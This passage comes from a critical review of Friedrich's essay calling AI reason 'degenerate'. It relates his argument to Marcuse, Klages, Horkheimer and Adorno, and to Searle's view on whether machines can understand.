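Friedrich argues that the degenerate reason of AI comes from a rationality that people had already narrowed, taking science as its only model and becoming intoxicated by each new technical development. He made a similar argument about the internet in 2012, when he traced its networks back to an older way of thinking. Because he holds that the machines descend from this narrowed idea of reason, and that natural reason was always richer, he can call their reason degenerate while insisting that it has nothing to do with human intelligence.

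He had come to judge that narrowed thinking more harshly. In 2018 he had called digitalisation a joy, but by 2023 he was calling the kind of reason that comes from a science-centred outlook degenerate. He still thought highly of natural reason.

Riethmüller points out that this diagnosis has forerunners whom Friedrich doesn't name. Herbert Marcuse argued in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) that industrial society reduces reason to a technical instrument and so loses the ability to question its own aims. Riethmüller also mentions Ludwig Klages, whom he considers partly problematic. Klages, a German thinker of the early twentieth century, treated the intellect as an enemy of life and was also an antisemite. Friedrich doesn't share that hostility to the intellect, since he criticises one kind of reason in favour of a fuller kind. But his praise for the wild beauty of natural reason invites the comparison,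 and a page explaining the difference would have helped him.

Friedrich could also have found a better answer to what machines lack in the work of Marcuse's Frankfurt School colleagues. Hayner (2025), in *Maschinendämmerung*, argues that large language models seem to fulfil the School's diagnosis of instrumental reason almost uncannily. Max Horkheimer and Theodor W. Adorno had said that such reason eliminates the bodily side of thinking. On Hayner's reading, organising people's senses along machine-like lines once did this less visibly, and the computer now does it openly. Friedrich had made the absence of the body central to his criticism of online networks a decade earlier. If he said that understanding needs a body that can get hurt, or at least something to lose, "intelligence goes beyond reason" would have a definite meaning, and readers could debate whether it is true.

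Friedrich closes the essay with an outlook on strong AI. He agrees with Searle, and if running a program is never enough for understanding, ChatGPT's successors will remain weak AI no matter how many physics problems they solve. Searle didn't rule out thinking machines, but he held that one would need causal powers equivalent to a brain's, which no program supplies on its own. Friedrich's definition of intelligence as a practice suggests another route, through what a machine does and has at stake rather than what it is made of. A robot that had to look after itself in the forester's wood, and that suffered when it misjudged a tree, would be a much harder case for him than a chatbot.
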